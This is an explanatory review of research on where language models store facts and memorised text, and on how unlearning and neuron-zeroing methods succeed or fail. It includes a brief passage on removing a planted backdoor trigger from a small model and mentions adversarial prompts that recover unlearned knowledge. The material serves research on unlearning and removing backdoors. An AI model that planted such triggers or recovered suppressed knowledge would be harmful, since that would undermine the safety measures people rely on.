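Niu and colleagues applied the method to a rule of grammar, which few people would call a fact. English requires "this" and "that" before singular nouns, and "these" and "those" before plural ones. They ran the search on BERT with 1,000 sentences for each combination of determiner and noun. One neuron appeared in the results for every combination with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that".

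Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including some that were not part of the search, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

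The neurons for grammar were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and were similarly consistent across prompts. Finding a few consistent neurons is therefore not evidence of factual knowledge in particular. The factual neurons may still hold facts, since a model could keep both kinds of information in its MLPs.

The edits rarely changed the model's choice. In the main test, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it. In three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite results by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons do not store the information. But the same results would be expected if the neurons hold part of the information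 and other parts of the model hold enough of the rest.

ROME changes answers far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its edits carry over to related statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Both kinds of failure were common on larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. Niu and colleagues argue that the MLPs contain patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. The model may instead store a separate copy of a fact for each direction or phrasing, and ROME may have changed only one. In either case, an unlearning method that suppresses one phrasing could leave the information available through another.

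### Zeroing high-scoring neurons can help the model answer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested the score on the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Balogh had already described a group of 27 neurons in that layer based on their behaviour on Wikipedia text. Seven of them are active on most words, and five others push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and".

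Balogh then scored the layer's 3,072 neurons on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt belonged to the group of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If these neurons stored individual facts, a question about Paris and one about Jupiter should have had different neurons in the top 20.

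Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell noticeably for only one. A developer who zeroed these neurons to remove a fact would usually have made the model more likely to state it.

Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which affect where traffic goes without containing the destination. On this account, attention has already brought the fact into the running state, and the last MLP adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Removing neurons that favour "the" lets the model output "Paris". Integrated gradients give such neurons high scores because they strongly influence the output.

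The result may be consistent with the derivation, depending on how the neurons were ranked. If a neuron's score equals P(w̄) − P(0), zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Balogh doesn't state whether the ranking took the sign into account. If it used absolute values, neurons with large negative scores, which suppress the answer, would rank near the top, and zeroing them would raise the answer's probability.

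If all 20 scores were positive, the neurons must interact. Suppose the answer normally has a probability of 0.50. Zeroing either of two neurons lowers it to 0.40, so each neuron scores 0.10, but zeroing both raises it to 0.60. This could happen if each neuron adds a large vector that mostly cancels the other's. If the software scales the whole layer at once, a positive score doesn't guarantee that zeroing even that one neuron will lower the probability.

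The experiment covered one small model, one layer and 20 prompts. Balogh found no similar group in earlier layers, so the last MLP may be a special case. Balogh also took the top 20 neurons for each prompt, while Dai and colleagues kept about four that recurred across wordings of the same fact. Their filter might not remove general-purpose neurons, since a neuron that scores highly on every prompt does so on every wording of one fact. But such neurons can't have been common among the ones they selected in BERT, because facts from different relations had almost no selected neurons in common. Balogh's experiment doesn't settle whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

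### Ten neurons in Llama-7B

The best evidence that a few neurons matter a great deal comes from a different score. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, take the running state x just before an MLP adds its output, and let v be the contribution of one neuron. They convert x and x + v directly into word probabilities, as if no later layers existed:

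score = log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x)

This method identifies neurons that push the model's output directly towards the answer. The researchers tested it on 3,141 sentences with Llama-7B and 1,350 with GPT2-large. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring neurons and ran the model again. They repeated the test with sets of ten neurons chosen by other methods.

| How they chose the ten neurons | Probability of the right answer, GPT2-large | Probability of the right answer, Llama-7B |
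|---|---|---|
| None zeroed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Zeroing just ten of Llama-7B's 352,256 MLP neurons cut the answer's probability by more than half. The other selections show that zeroing ten prominent neurons doesn't always have this effect. Zeroing the most active ones slightly raised the average probability in both models, which resembles Balogh's result.

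So Balogh's finding doesn't extend to every neuron-level score. Some neurons help the model give the right answer, and a score that measures their direct effect on that answer can find them. But the effect is on a word, so a neuron that favours "French" would make the right answer more likely when the model is asked for the official language of France, and perhaps of Monaco too. All three of Yu and Ananiadou's measures concern the target answer, so they don't show whether zeroing the neurons damages other facts with the same answer. A developer would also want to know what supplies the remaining 9.2%.

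### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Backup sets of neurons may account for some of the remainder. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for sets of neurons that could each support the same fact. They took the knowledge neurons found by an earlier method, grouped them by how strongly they were connected, and kept each group that could produce the answer on its own.

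In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with two groups, the average drop was 7.9% for one group and 53% for both. If the effects added up, suppressing both would have lowered the probability by about 16%. This is close to the earlier two-store example, except that suppressing a single store there would have had no effect.

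Removing one group can have little effect even if the groups are not complete copies of each other. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the right one leads by 6 points before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Each group adds 4 points to that lead. The right word then has a probability of 99.8%. Removing one group leaves a lead of 2 points and a probability of 88%, while removing both puts the word 2 points behind, at 12%. Removing one group has little effect here because the model has more support for the answer than it needs.

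Chen and colleagues chose groups of neurons that could work alone, so their averages don't show how common such backups are across all facts. They also searched only among neurons that another method had flagged. Any backups that method missed were left out, so the true number may be higher.

### Different neurons for different wordings

A model may also rely on different neurons for different wordings of the same question. Dai and colleagues filter neurons on the assumption that the real knowledge neurons are the same for every wording and that the others reflect grammar or vocabulary. Suppose one neuron supports a fact in five of its nine wordings and a second neuron supports it in the other four. Neither reaches the 70% threshold, so the filter discards both, even though together they account for every wording.

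No experiment described here directly measures how often this happens, but some results suggest that it does. For the six factual relations that Niu and colleagues list, the threshold had to average between 51.5% and 81.4% to leave two to five neurons. At the lower end, a neuron could count as holding the fact even if it scored poorly on almost half the wordings.

Chen and colleagues also altered questions by adding, replacing or deleting a token. Suppressing the backup groups made the models' answers more sensitive to these changes than suppressing the same number of random neurons did. Neurons that seem redundant for one form of a question can therefore matter for another. But the altered questions contained errors and special characters, so they were less natural than ordinary reworded questions.

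In *The Knowledge Microscope*, the same group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later argued that individual neurons are the wrong unit and used sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On two Gemma-2 models, removing a fact's features lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing its knowledge neurons. The neurons also responded more to unrelated facts than the features did. When the researchers erased invented private details, the feature-based method succeeded more often, and its effect carried over better to rephrased questions.

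The strongest features came from the running state after the MLP, which also contains what attention and earlier layers have added. Removing them can therefore block a fact that the MLP never stored. Features taken from the MLP's own activations make a fairer comparison with neurons, and removing those had only about a tenth less effect. This suggests that the MLP's contribution to a fact is spread over combinations of neurons, many of which also contribute to other facts. If so, zeroing whole neurons would remove only part of the target fact and would also damage other facts.

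Testing whether neurons store a fact requires varying the question in several ways. A developer could use one set of wordings to find the neurons, zero them, and then ask the model about the same fact in new wordings, about other facts with the same answer, and about other facts of the same type. If the neurons held only the target fact, zeroing them would affect the model's answers to the first group of questions but not the other two.

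## Tracing the output or finding the lookup: two ways to place an unlearning update

Zeroing a few neurons can weaken a fact but leave enough of it elsewhere for the model to answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) instead ask which whole MLP layers to train so that a fact doesn't come back when someone asks about it differently. Training a group of MLPs they identified by studying how the model recalls facts worked far better than training the parts ranked highest by causal tracing or by a faster gradient score. This is some of the best evidence that choosing the right location helps unlearning, although training the whole model also did well on several of their tests.

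### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo and colleagues divide factual recall into two stages, building on earlier work that includes a Google DeepMind team's study of how a model recalls the sport an athlete plays. During lookup, MLPs add facts about the subject to its running state, so after the model reads "Michael Jordan", the state there also represents basketball. During extraction, later attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs help turn it into the word "basketball". Meng and colleagues had described the roles of middle MLPs and attention in much the same way. The division is a simplification, since Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found several independent mechanisms that each add some support for the right answer.

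The distinction matters for unlearning because a model may use different extraction parts for different kinds of prompt. If unlearning damages only the parts that complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the state at "Jordan" still contains basketball, and the model may extract it through other parts when answering a multiple-choice question. Damaging the lookup should affect both prompts.

Scores based on the output can easily favour extraction. Suppose five MLPs each supply a fifth of the evidence for "basketball", and a single attention head carries all of it to the end of the prompt. Corrupting the head removes all the evidence, while corrupting one MLP removes only a fifth, so the head gets the top score even though the MLPs supplied the evidence.

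Attribution patching, the gradient score, favoured later MLPs on the sports facts in all three models that Guo and colleagues tested. Causal tracing also favoured later MLPs in Gemma-7B, but in the other two models, especially Gemma-2-9B, it selected some of the lookup MLPs as well. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. The parameter counts match the size of Gemma-2-9B's weight matrices, so these figures probably come from that model, where causal tracing came closest to identifying the lookup MLPs.

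### What attribution patching misses

Attribution patching is an approximation to activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing is one version of activation patching. Let a be the activation, δ the change that the replacement makes to it, and M a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The true effect is

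M(a + δ) − M(a)

Measuring this takes a separate run for every part of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating it from the gradient:

attribution patching score = ∇M(a) · δ

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every part at once. This saves a lot of computation, because the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

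Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the estimate can miss an important part. In one, the output is flat near the current activation, as in the earlier example of a fact stored twice, so the part scores zero even if replacing its activation would change the output a lot. This happens in attention when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. They fix this case by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows.

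The estimate can also fail when a part's direct and indirect effects oppose each other. Suppose a part raises the answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 10 − 10 = 0. To catch such parts, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient many times, each time blocking its path through a different layer. Even without these repairs, attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried.

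Attribution patching errors can be large for factual recall. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching scores for attention heads with the true effects measured by activation patching. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was 53% of the range of true effects in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B. In GPT-2, on a task that involves copying the right name, attribution patching ranked the head with the seventh-largest effect 27th.

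Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network. They correct for this by adding ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4% on the name-copying task, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on factual recall. Attribution patching may therefore have done badly in Guo and colleagues' tests partly because it estimated the effects poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because causal tracing measures effects directly and also did badly.

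### How Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers

The three models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The sports facts covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. At each layer, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so Guo and colleagues treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the representation of the sport, but they left these out because earlier work had attributed the main role to MLPs.

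CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so Guo and colleagues used path patching, which corrupts only the route between two chosen parts. They first treated the heads and MLPs with a large direct effect on the answer as the extraction parts. They then selected the MLPs that most affected the answer through those parts. This selection still depends on the output, but it excludes any effect an MLP has through other routes.

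They trained the selected parts to give a false answer, or to stop giving the true one, while preserving other facts and performance on general text. For comparison, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random, with the same number of parameters in each selection. They also trained random MLPs, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

### Direct questions and multiple choice

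In one test, the models had to forget that basketball players play basketball. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would give 25%.

| Parts trained | Forgotten athletes, direct question | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
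| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The attribution patching result fits the theory well. The model never gave the right sport when asked directly, but still chose it from a list 76.7% of the time. The causal tracing and random results are harder to interpret because those models had not fully forgotten the facts even in the original format.

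Whole-model training also brought multiple-choice accuracy below 25%, which is about what a model with no knowledge of the athletes would score. A much lower score suggests that the model is avoiding the right answer, so the lookup edit's 11.0% doesn't show more complete forgetting than 19.6%. The lookup edit did slightly less damage to general knowledge and to facts about other athletes.

The lookup edit had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues assigned a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes. In the original format, the model learned the new answers about equally well with every selection. On multiple-choice questions, it gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often with the lookup edit than with the other selections. But when they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most selections worked about equally well, with the lookup edit slightly ahead on multiple choice.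 The lookup edit also gave the best multiple-choice results on CounterFact.

### Relearning and internal states

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited at the parts chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the answers, compared with about 20% for the lookup edit. However, training the whole model, all MLPs or either random selection was competitive with the lookup edit. The test is therefore good evidence against the output-based selections, but little evidence that finding the lookup beats not localising at all. On CounterFact, models recovered no more than 7% under any selection, which left little to compare.

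Guo and colleagues also trained probes on the athletes they had not edited, then used those probes to look for the original sport of the edited ones. In early layers, the probes found it almost 100% of the time after output-based edits, but much less often after the lookup edit. This difference is partly due to where the edits were made, since training only later layers can't change the states before them. The original sport does remain in the early layers after output-based edits, but the probe results don't independently confirm that the lookup was the best place to edit. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as training the lookup.

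### Could something else explain the gain?

The number of trained parameters is an unlikely explanation, since most selections had the same number. Guo and colleagues also tried zeroing weights inside each selection instead of training them. When they zeroed the same number of weights in each, the lookup still did best on multiple-choice questions, but tests with reworded CounterFact prompts and similar facts showed no clear difference.

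Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Guo and colleagues searched for good settings for the lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, and every other selection borrowed its settings from one of these. They did not use the robustness tests to choose the settings, which makes the comparison fairer. But for the 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, the false answer had a training weight of 5.0 with the lookup, 0.1 with causal tracing and 0.2 with the whole model. In Llama-3-8B the weights were 5.0, 2.0 and 2.0. In Gemma-2-9B the order was reversed, with 1.0 for the lookup and 5.0 for the other two. A higher weight could itself help the false answer carry over to another format. The reported gap is an average over the three models, so it's difficult to tell how much this mattered.

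Layer choice is the biggest gap in the controls. The lookup MLPs for sports are in consecutive early layers, while random MLPs can come from anywhere in the model, so the benefit might come from training any block of early MLPs, whether or not it does the lookup. Guo and colleagues could have tested this with blocks of the same size starting at, say, layers 9 and 16. If a block just outside the lookup worked as well, a developer could skip the analysis and use a fixed rule, much as Hase and colleagues recommended for editing.

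However, training early layers probably wouldn't work for every kind of unlearning. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that later layers worked better overall, mainly because updating them gave more protection against attacks that test whether an example was in the training data. For toxic language in Llama3.1-8B, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found that middle-to-late layers were especially useful and that which layers were updated mattered nearly as much as how many.

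The method also takes a lot of manual work. The probes need many subjects and a few possible answers, which suits a dataset of athletes and three sports. A request that a company delete someone's home address is a different problem, and these experiments don't show that the lookup for an address would happen in the same layers.

### Related results from 2026

Several later studies bear on parts of this argument, but none repeats the sports experiment. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning. The states hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply, which fits the idea that ordinary unlearning mostly disrupts extraction.

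*Where Identity Lives* (2026) used causal tracing and two other analyses, one of which transplants weights between models, to choose which MLP layers to train in models that handle both images and text. Training these layers was important for removing a person's identity without damaging other knowledge. So causal tracing may still help choose where to update a model when other tests support it.

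Training can also move the knowledge or skill that a developer has located. *Navigating by Old Maps* argues that this is less of a problem for factual knowledge than for skills that depend mainly on attention, because the MLPs that support factual knowledge resist such movement. This would help explain why choosing a location in advance can beat a random choice in unlearning. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that targeting the right weights helps. They planted facts in known weights and found that unlearning at those weights resisted attempts to recover the facts.

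### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

Guo and colleagues tested what models could still answer or represent, while Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the weights in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They built the ConceptVectors benchmark from individual value vectors that each seem to encode one concept, such as Harry Potter or Netflix.

To interpret a value vector, Hong and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For one vector in LLaMA2-7B-chat, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". They used GPT-4 to rate how clearly each vector's top 200 tokens expressed a concept, then reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each vector and kept the vector only if this substantially changed the model's answers about that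 concept but not about five others. This left 105 vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B.

They then ran several unlearning methods on these concepts. In the table, cosine similarity compares the concept vector before and after unlearning, where 1 means its direction did not change. BLEU measures how closely the model's answers match its original ones, so 1 means identical answers. The table's version of MEMIT, an editing method, is adapted to remove facts. Needle is an oracle that adds noise to the known concept vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone.

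| Method (LLaMA2-7B-chat) | Cosine similarity of the concept vector | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Negative preference optimisation with a penalty for other changes | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| The same, training only the MLP output matrices | 0.999 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
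| Needle | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

The fine-tuning methods changed the answers greatly but the vectors very little, even when they trained only the matrices containing those vectors. An unchanged vector could still be harmless if unlearning had stopped the model from activating it. Hong and colleagues checked this for ten concepts and found that the average activation fell from 2.50 in the original model to 2.14 after a version of gradient ascent that protects other text, and to 1.42 after preference training towards answers about other concepts. The models therefore still used the vectors, though less strongly.

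Two adversarial prompts, written to elicit the unlearned knowledge, raised the activations to about 3.1 after gradient ascent and 2.1 after preference training. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that such attacks undo the suppression. But the same prompts raised activations by a similar amount in the original model, so the rise isn't specific to unlearning.

Needle shows that a single vector can matter. Damaging the target concept's vector lowered the target's BLEU to 0.462, while damaging a random concept vector left it close to 1. The edit was not very selective in this test, since BLEU for other concepts also fell, to 0.534. It was more selective in a trial with adversarial prompts and ten concepts chosen to overlap little, where some settings kept BLEU for other concepts between 0.7 and 0.8 while holding the target at 0.05 or below. Hong and colleagues included only concepts for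 which they could find an influential vector, so concepts spread over many vectors may be much harder to remove this way.

The concept vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat are in layers 12 to 27, well after the layers where Guo and colleagues found the sports lookup in their models. Hong and colleagues left out early layers because the vectors there seemed too general or grammatical when converted into words. Their method favours vectors that push the output directly towards particular words, and some of these may be part of what Guo and colleagues call extraction. If so, erasing them could leave the earlier lookup intact. Testing this would require applying both methods to the same model, with one relearning test after erasing the concept vectors and another after training the lookup layers.

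## Memorised text planted in known neurons

Most of the experiments so far couldn't check an attribution score against the right answer, because nobody knew where the model stored the fact. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang and colleagues (a different group from the one that censored TOFU answers) trained a few chosen value vectors to hold a new sentence, then checked whether five attribution scores could find those vectors. They also tested the scores on text that models had memorised in ordinary training.

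All five scores did far better than chance. Two scores adapted from network pruning did best, while occlusion and integrated gradients did worse and took much longer to compute.

### Five ways to score neurons for one sequence

Each score ranks MLP neurons by how much they help the model reproduce one sequence. For occlusion, Chang and colleagues removed one neuron at a time and measured how much the loss on the sequence rose. For integrated gradients, they scaled each layer's neurons together, following the replication of the knowledge-neuron results. The activation score multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its value vector.

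The two pruning-based scores, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask for every neuron. The mask mᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the neuron's activation. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks to minimise

loss on the sequence + λ × penalty for masks above zero

The model must therefore keep reciting the text with as few neurons as possible, and neurons whose masks stay high get high scores. In Slimming, every mask starts at 1 and the penalty is the sum of the masks. This can leave a mask at 0.3, say, which is neither on nor off. Hard Concrete draws each mask at random during training:

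mᵢ = clip(1.2 × σ((θᵢ + log(u/(1 − u)))/β) − 0.1)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squashes its input into the same range, β is a setting, and "clip" changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The stretching and clipping make many masks exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts θᵢ, the penalty is the expected number of masks above zero, and the final score is σ(θᵢ).

Scoring one sequence in a model with 6.9 billion parameters took 0.3 seconds with the activation score, 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and 8.5 hours with occlusion. Occlusion would have taken about six months to score 500 sequences on the same graphics card, so Chang and colleagues left it out for that model.

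### Finding a planted sentence

For the planted test, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they started from a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model gave each word a probability of about 95%. They then measured recall, the share of the neurons with trained vectors that ranked among the top neurons by a given attribution score.

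The table shows recall when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of a model's neurons and each score was used to pick 0.5% of all its neurons. In the smallest model, the sentence was planted in 37 neurons, and 184 were picked with each score. The Pythia models are open and have public training data.

| Score | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 96.4% | 63.6% | 85.9% | 55.8% |
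| Slimming | 95.4% | 54.0% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Occlusion | 91.9% | 31.1% | 25.8% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 75.5% | 6.0% | 21.9% | 28.9% |
| Activation | 23.4% | 6.7% | 40.5% | 50.2% |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Recall was generally higher when each score was used to pick 0.5% of the neurons in every layer instead, because all five scores favour the lowest layers when they rank the whole model at once. With this per-layer selection, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models.

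Occlusion nearly matched the pruning-based scores in the smallest model but fell far behind in the larger ones. This may be because 0.1% of a larger model's neurons is over 300, so each neuron holds less of the sentence and removing only one has less effect. Chang and colleagues rank the activation score last overall, but in this version of the test it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models.

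A score can have high recall even when most of its picks are wrong. If it picks five times as many neurons as the experimenters planted the sentence in, at least four-fifths of its picks will be wrong. When Hard Concrete picked only as many neurons as the experimenters had used, between 29% and 51% of its picks were right. A developer who retrained or deleted all of those picks would alter many neurons that had nothing to do with the sentence.

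### Deleting text the model memorised in training

Nobody knows which neurons hold text that a model memorised in ordinary training, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons each attribution score identified and measured the effect on the model's recall. They collected 105 sequences that GPT2-XL can recite, including Bible verses, mailing addresses and the signs of the zodiac, and 505 for each Pythia model. They measured accuracy by giving the model the true text up to each point and checking whether its top choice for the next token was right. Accuracy was about 99% before they zeroed any neurons.

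They then zeroed 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% is about 2,500 neurons. Each cell below gives the percentage-point fall in accuracy on the target sequence, then on other memorised sequences.

| Score (0.5% of neurons zeroed) | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
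| Occlusion | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activation | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

As in the knowledge-neuron tests, active neurons are a tougher comparison than random ones. On Pythia-2.8B, occlusion deleted about as much of the target as the activation score, but did less than half as much damage to other memorised text. So occlusion finds neurons that matter more for the target than for other text.

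Integrated gradients look the most selective, partly because they delete less of the target text. Dropping Hard Concrete's top 0.1% of neurons erased roughly as much of it as dropping the top 0.5% by integrated gradients. At those settings, Hard Concrete did slightly less damage to other memorised text in GPT2-XL (2.4 points against 3.4) and Pythia-6.9B (3.8 against 4.9) but more in Pythia-2.8B (3.7 against 2.1), so neither score is clearly more selective.

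After Hard Concrete's deletions, Pythia-6.9B still predicted 42% of the target's tokens correctly. Some of these tokens may have been easy to guess rather than memorised. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) found that Pythia models guess a significant share of the text usually counted as memorised. Chang and colleagues had no copy of the model trained without the text, so they couldn't separate guessed tokens from memorised ones.

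The memorised text also seems to be spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, zeroing about 300 neurons across 47 layers removed much more of a sequence than zeroing the same number in any one layer, except the lowest. Zeroing neurons in the lowest layer badly damaged other memorised text too.

### Why the learned masks did better

Chang and colleagues think the pruning-based scores did better because they account for many neurons at once. Occlusion tests each neuron while all the others still work, and these separate effects did not reliably predict the effect of zeroing hundreds together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem with neurons critical for general language ability. Masking them one at a time did not disrupt the model, because the remaining ones partly compensated.

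Learned masks can still miss a fact stored twice. They are trained to keep as few neurons as possible while still producing the text, and in the earlier example, min(1, a + b), one store is enough. Keeping the second only adds to the Hard Concrete penalty, so the second store's mask should fall to 0. If a developer then deletes the highest-scoring store, the other can still produce the text. Searching again after the deletion would reveal it.

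The masks also don't measure how much the model needs a neuron for other text. A neuron that the model needs for ordinary English also helps it recite the target, so its mask stays high and the developer deletes it. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, addressed this with BalancedSubnet, which learns masks for individual weights and adds a penalty for selecting weights that the model needs for other text. Their Subnet method is the same without that penalty. They tested both on Pythia, using memorised sequences from Chang and colleagues' work.

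| Method (Pythia-6.9B) | Sequences still memorised | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activation | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Subnet | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage to other text but left slightly more text memorised. The activation score also beat Hard Concrete on both measures, which reverses Chang and colleagues' ranking. Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately and counted only word-for-word recitation, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, the reversal suggests that the ranking of neuron scores depends on the task.

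Whether deletion works also depends on the type of memorised text. In a four-layer language model, deletions based on any of the five neuron scores removed all the memorised sequences that contained random errors, but none removed a backdoor, a trigger that made the model repeat one fixed token. BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor completely, though perplexity rose from 63 to 72.

### Self-repair

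Occlusion may also give misleading scores because of self-repair, in which later parts of a model partly compensate when an earlier part stops working. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They measured how much each attention layer's own output added to the answer's score before conversion to a probability. They then replaced that output with one from a different prompt and measured how far the answer's score fell.

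The fall was usually smaller than the layer's own contribution, although it should have been at least as large because the replacement might also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, the rest of the model made up for about 70% of the loss. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which often push the leading answer down, also did so less. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a part as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

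Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* when they ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model made up the other 0.3, so occlusion shows only 40% of what the head contributed. The amount of repair varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

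Part of the repair is a side effect of scaling. Before predicting a word, a transformer divides its running state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

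For example, if the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found that zeroing a head can disturb the scale more than replacing its output with its output on other text.

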